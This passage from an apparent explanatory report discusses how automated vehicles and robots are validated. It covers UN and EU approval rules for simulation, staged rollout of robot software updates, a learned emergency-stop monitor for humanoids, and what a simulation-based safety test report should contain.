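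According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global technical regulation requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world testing. They must also present a safety case, a documented argument that the system can drive safely, and monitor their vehicles after deployment. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft relied on this kind of assurance rather than explicit performance figures. An amendment submitted in June, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulator.

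The UN rules may leave assessors more freedom to use simulation than the EU regulation does. Assessors run confirmatory tests to check the claims in a safety case. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed an explanation of the draft UN Regulation that would allow these tests to be virtual if they are expected to stay within the simulator's scope and capability (summarized by GlobalAutoRegs). An assessor could then confirm a claim without running a physical test, although the manufacturer would still have to test on a track and in the real world.

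Much of the practical detail was still open when the forum voted. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists draft guidance that a UN working party was due to discuss in September. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026), a May workshop on using virtual tests in UN vehicle rules generally had left uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the points still to be agreed. These points determine how much confidence a simulated pass justifies. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA welcomed the two regulations but called them the beginning of an evolving framework, not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

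### Releasing a new version in stages

Regulators can approve automated vehicles with limits on their number or use. Since 2022, EU manufacturers have been able to register driverless vehicles under a scheme limited to 1,500 a year for each vehicle type. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) begins to lift that limit, starting with valet parking, for which the car may drive at no more than 30 km/h. Manufacturers of automated vehicles must also report every year whether the vehicles perform on the road as assessed before launch. These reports can reveal simulator errors that the approval tests missed, but only after the vehicles have driven in real traffic.

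Software updates need similar care because a new version can behave differently from the one that passed. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin and colleagues put each new version of a robot skill through several stages:

1. The software checks whether the robot's other programs can still call the skill and whether the existing safety rules still constrain it.
2. The new version runs in a sandbox, an isolated test environment.
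3. In shadow deployment, it receives the same live inputs as the active version and proposes actions, but does not control the robot.
4. It takes control only if its results pass a threshold.
5. The software continues to monitor it, and returns to the old version if its behaviour deteriorates.

The sandbox and shadow stages also test whether recovery still works, for example whether the robot can still abort the new skill safely.

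The researchers compared this process with installing every new version directly. They simulated a robot arm in the physics engine PyBullet through six rounds of upgrades and repeated the experiment with 15 random seeds (starting values for a program's random numbers). Direct upgrades achieved 72.9% task success, but the rate of unsafe activations reached 60% by the last round. Staged upgrades achieved 67.4% and never activated an unsafe version. Never upgrading would also have avoided unsafe activations, but the robot would not have improved.

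The difference in unsafe activations is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the zero is less certain. If the 60% refers to the 15 repetitions, it means nine of them, and zero unsafe activations in 15 independent repetitions is compatible with a true rate of up to 18%. The checks caught only 75% of the faulty versions in the separate screening test described earlier, so the zero may also depend on which faults the six rounds contained.

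Shadow deployment revealed 40% of the regressions (faults that an upgrade introduces) that sandbox tests had missed or could not show. This supports testing a new version on inputs that nobody prepared. But the "live" inputs came from a simulated robot, so the experiment doesn't measure how many faults shadow deployment would find with real cameras, motors and people. If PyBullet gets a gripper's friction wrong, the error affects both the sandbox and the shadow stage.

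In shadow mode on a real robot, the new version would receive real sensor readings, which could reveal faults that no simulation contains. But the robot would not carry out the new version's commands, so the test would not show their consequences. If the active version grips a glass with 20 newtons and the new version's command is for 28, the log records the difference but not whether the glass would have cracked. It also doesn't show how a person would have reacted if the robot had come 10 cm closer. To find out, the developer has to let the new version control the robot, starting with dummies or in a closed area.

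Rare faults also require long shadow runs. Suppose a new version makes a dangerous request once in 1,000 operating hours on average. In 100 hours of shadow deployment, the chance of seeing one is

$$1 - e^{-100/1000} \approx 10\%$$

Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3,000 hours. A fleet of 100 robots could collect these in 30 hours each, if they encounter the same range of situations as they would in a longer run.

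Rolling back to the old version can also fail. In the simulated experiment, rollback succeeded in 79.8% of the cases in which a version's behaviour drifted after activation. On a real robot, the old version may take over halfway through a movement it would never have started, for example with a glass already in the gripper. The robot then needs a way to stop safely from whatever position it is in.

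### A stop that begins from real data

Stopping is comparatively easy for an arm bolted to the floor, but a walking humanoid that loses power falls over. Its emergency stop is itself a movement: a fallback controller brings the robot into a stable standing posture. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to predict whether that movement would succeed from the robot's current state *x*. They define the chance of a safe stop as

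$$V_{\text{stop}}(x) = \Pr\left(\text{standing posture reached within } T_{\max}\text{, with no fall or collision on the way} \mid x\right)$$

Using real stops to learn which states are safe would mean letting the robot fall many times. The researchers instead recorded a real Unitree G1 humanoid as it picked up an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another place and put it down. They copied the recorded states into a simulator, triggered the stop there, and labelled each state as safe or unsafe according to the outcome. Only the stop depends on simulated physics, so errors in simulated walking or grasping cannot affect the recorded states.

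Most states are easy to judge, so the researchers took more samples from parts of the recordings that resembled the network's earlier mistakes. They tested the result on five real recordings that they had kept out of training:

| Sampling for training | Labelled states | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, 33 recordings | 4,099 | 94.1% | 70.0% |
| Uniform, 33 recordings | 6,820 | 93.3% | 77.3% |
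| Uniform, 20 recordings | 4,169 | 88.7% | 82.2% |

With the same 33 recordings, targeted sampling needed 40% fewer labels and recognised slightly more unsafe states, but it raised more false alarms. If 35% of states are unsafe, as in the training data, then out of 1,000 states the monitor would flag 329 of the 350 unsafe ones and 195 of the 650 safe ones. It would miss 21 unsafe states, and more than a third of its warnings would be false.

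These are hardware results only in a limited sense, because the test states came from a real robot but were labeled safe or unsafe using the simulator. The 94.1% therefore measures agreement with simulated stops, and Sun and colleagues report no comparison with the outcomes of real stops. If the simulated robot keeps its balance where the real one would fall, both the label and the monitor may be wrong, and the error would not show up in the score.

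Floor friction is an obvious candidate for such an error. In a purely simulated test, the monitor recognised 88.8% of unsafe states, but only 74.7% when the researchers raised the friction. On a floor with more grip, the feet stick instead of slipping slightly, and the robot tips over. Before relying on the monitor, a developer could put the robot in a harness on the actual floor and trigger stops from a sample of states, including some close to the monitor's threshold.

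Sun and colleagues claim that their monitor can meet the requirements of SIL 2, a safety integrity level for industrial protective functions. For functions used only occasionally, SIL 2 permits at most one failure in 100 demands. They base this claim on simulated tests in which the monitor, set to a cautious threshold, recognised more than 99% of unsafe states but also flagged 38% of safe ones. On the real recordings, it missed 5.9% of unsafe states, almost six times the permitted rate. A SIL assessment must also cover faults in the sensors, the computer and the stopping controller, and the paper reports no such assessment.

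It is also unclear what the robot should do after a warning. The monitor flags states in which it predicts that stopping will go wrong, for instance because a raised arm would hit the conveyor. The robot would have to stop before it reaches such a state, or first move back to one from which it can stop safely. Sun and colleagues leave both the switching logic and this kind of recovery to future work.

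### What should a test report state?

Readers of a safety result need to know which parts of the test were real and which rules applied. In its model report for vehicle approval, the European Commission asks for each test's objective, conditions, measured quantities, measuring devices, pass criteria and results, along with a comparison with the manufacturer's own documentation. It also asks why the assessors chose those scenarios.

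A report that relies on simulation needs further entries. The example below describes an invented wheeled robot in a hospital corridor:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | On this corridor's dry floor, the robot stays at least 0.5 m from a standing adult |
| Versions | Simulator, physics settings, random seeds, robot policy and safety filter, each with a version number |
| Profile | Human-shared profile; the filter may slow the robot; no human approval |
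| Limits | 0.5 m/s top speed; 0.5 m between outlines at the closest moment; 0.56 m in simulation |
| Timing | The simulated world runs while the policy computes; 0.2 seconds from detection to braking, measured on the robot |
| Physical reference tests | In 19 stops, the robot travelled up to 6 cm farther than in simulation; 60 corridor runs with a dummy |
| Results | No violations in 3,000 simulated or 60 real runs; the filter intervened in 4% of both |
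| Not tested | Wet floors, children, people walking towards the robot |

The claim comes first because it determines which of the other entries matter. For a claim about contact force, the reader needs to know the measuring device, the struck body part and the robot's posture, and the corridor runs are irrelevant. The profile and the filter's interventions show whether the policy kept its distance without correction. The timing entry is needed to tell whether the simulator paused while the robot computed its next action.

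If the 60 real runs are independent and representative, they show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 4.9%. The 3,000 simulated runs give a bound of 0.1%, but this applies to the real corridor only if the extra 6 cm covers every relevant difference between the corridor and the simulator. The developer should publish both bounds and state that condition next to the second.

The entries also show which evidence an update invalidates. If the hospital replaces the robot's laser scanner, the developer has to measure the delay again and repeat the runs with the dummy. New tyres require new stopping tests. If the robot then stops more than 6 cm past the point the simulator predicts, the simulated limit of 0.56 m is no longer strict enough.
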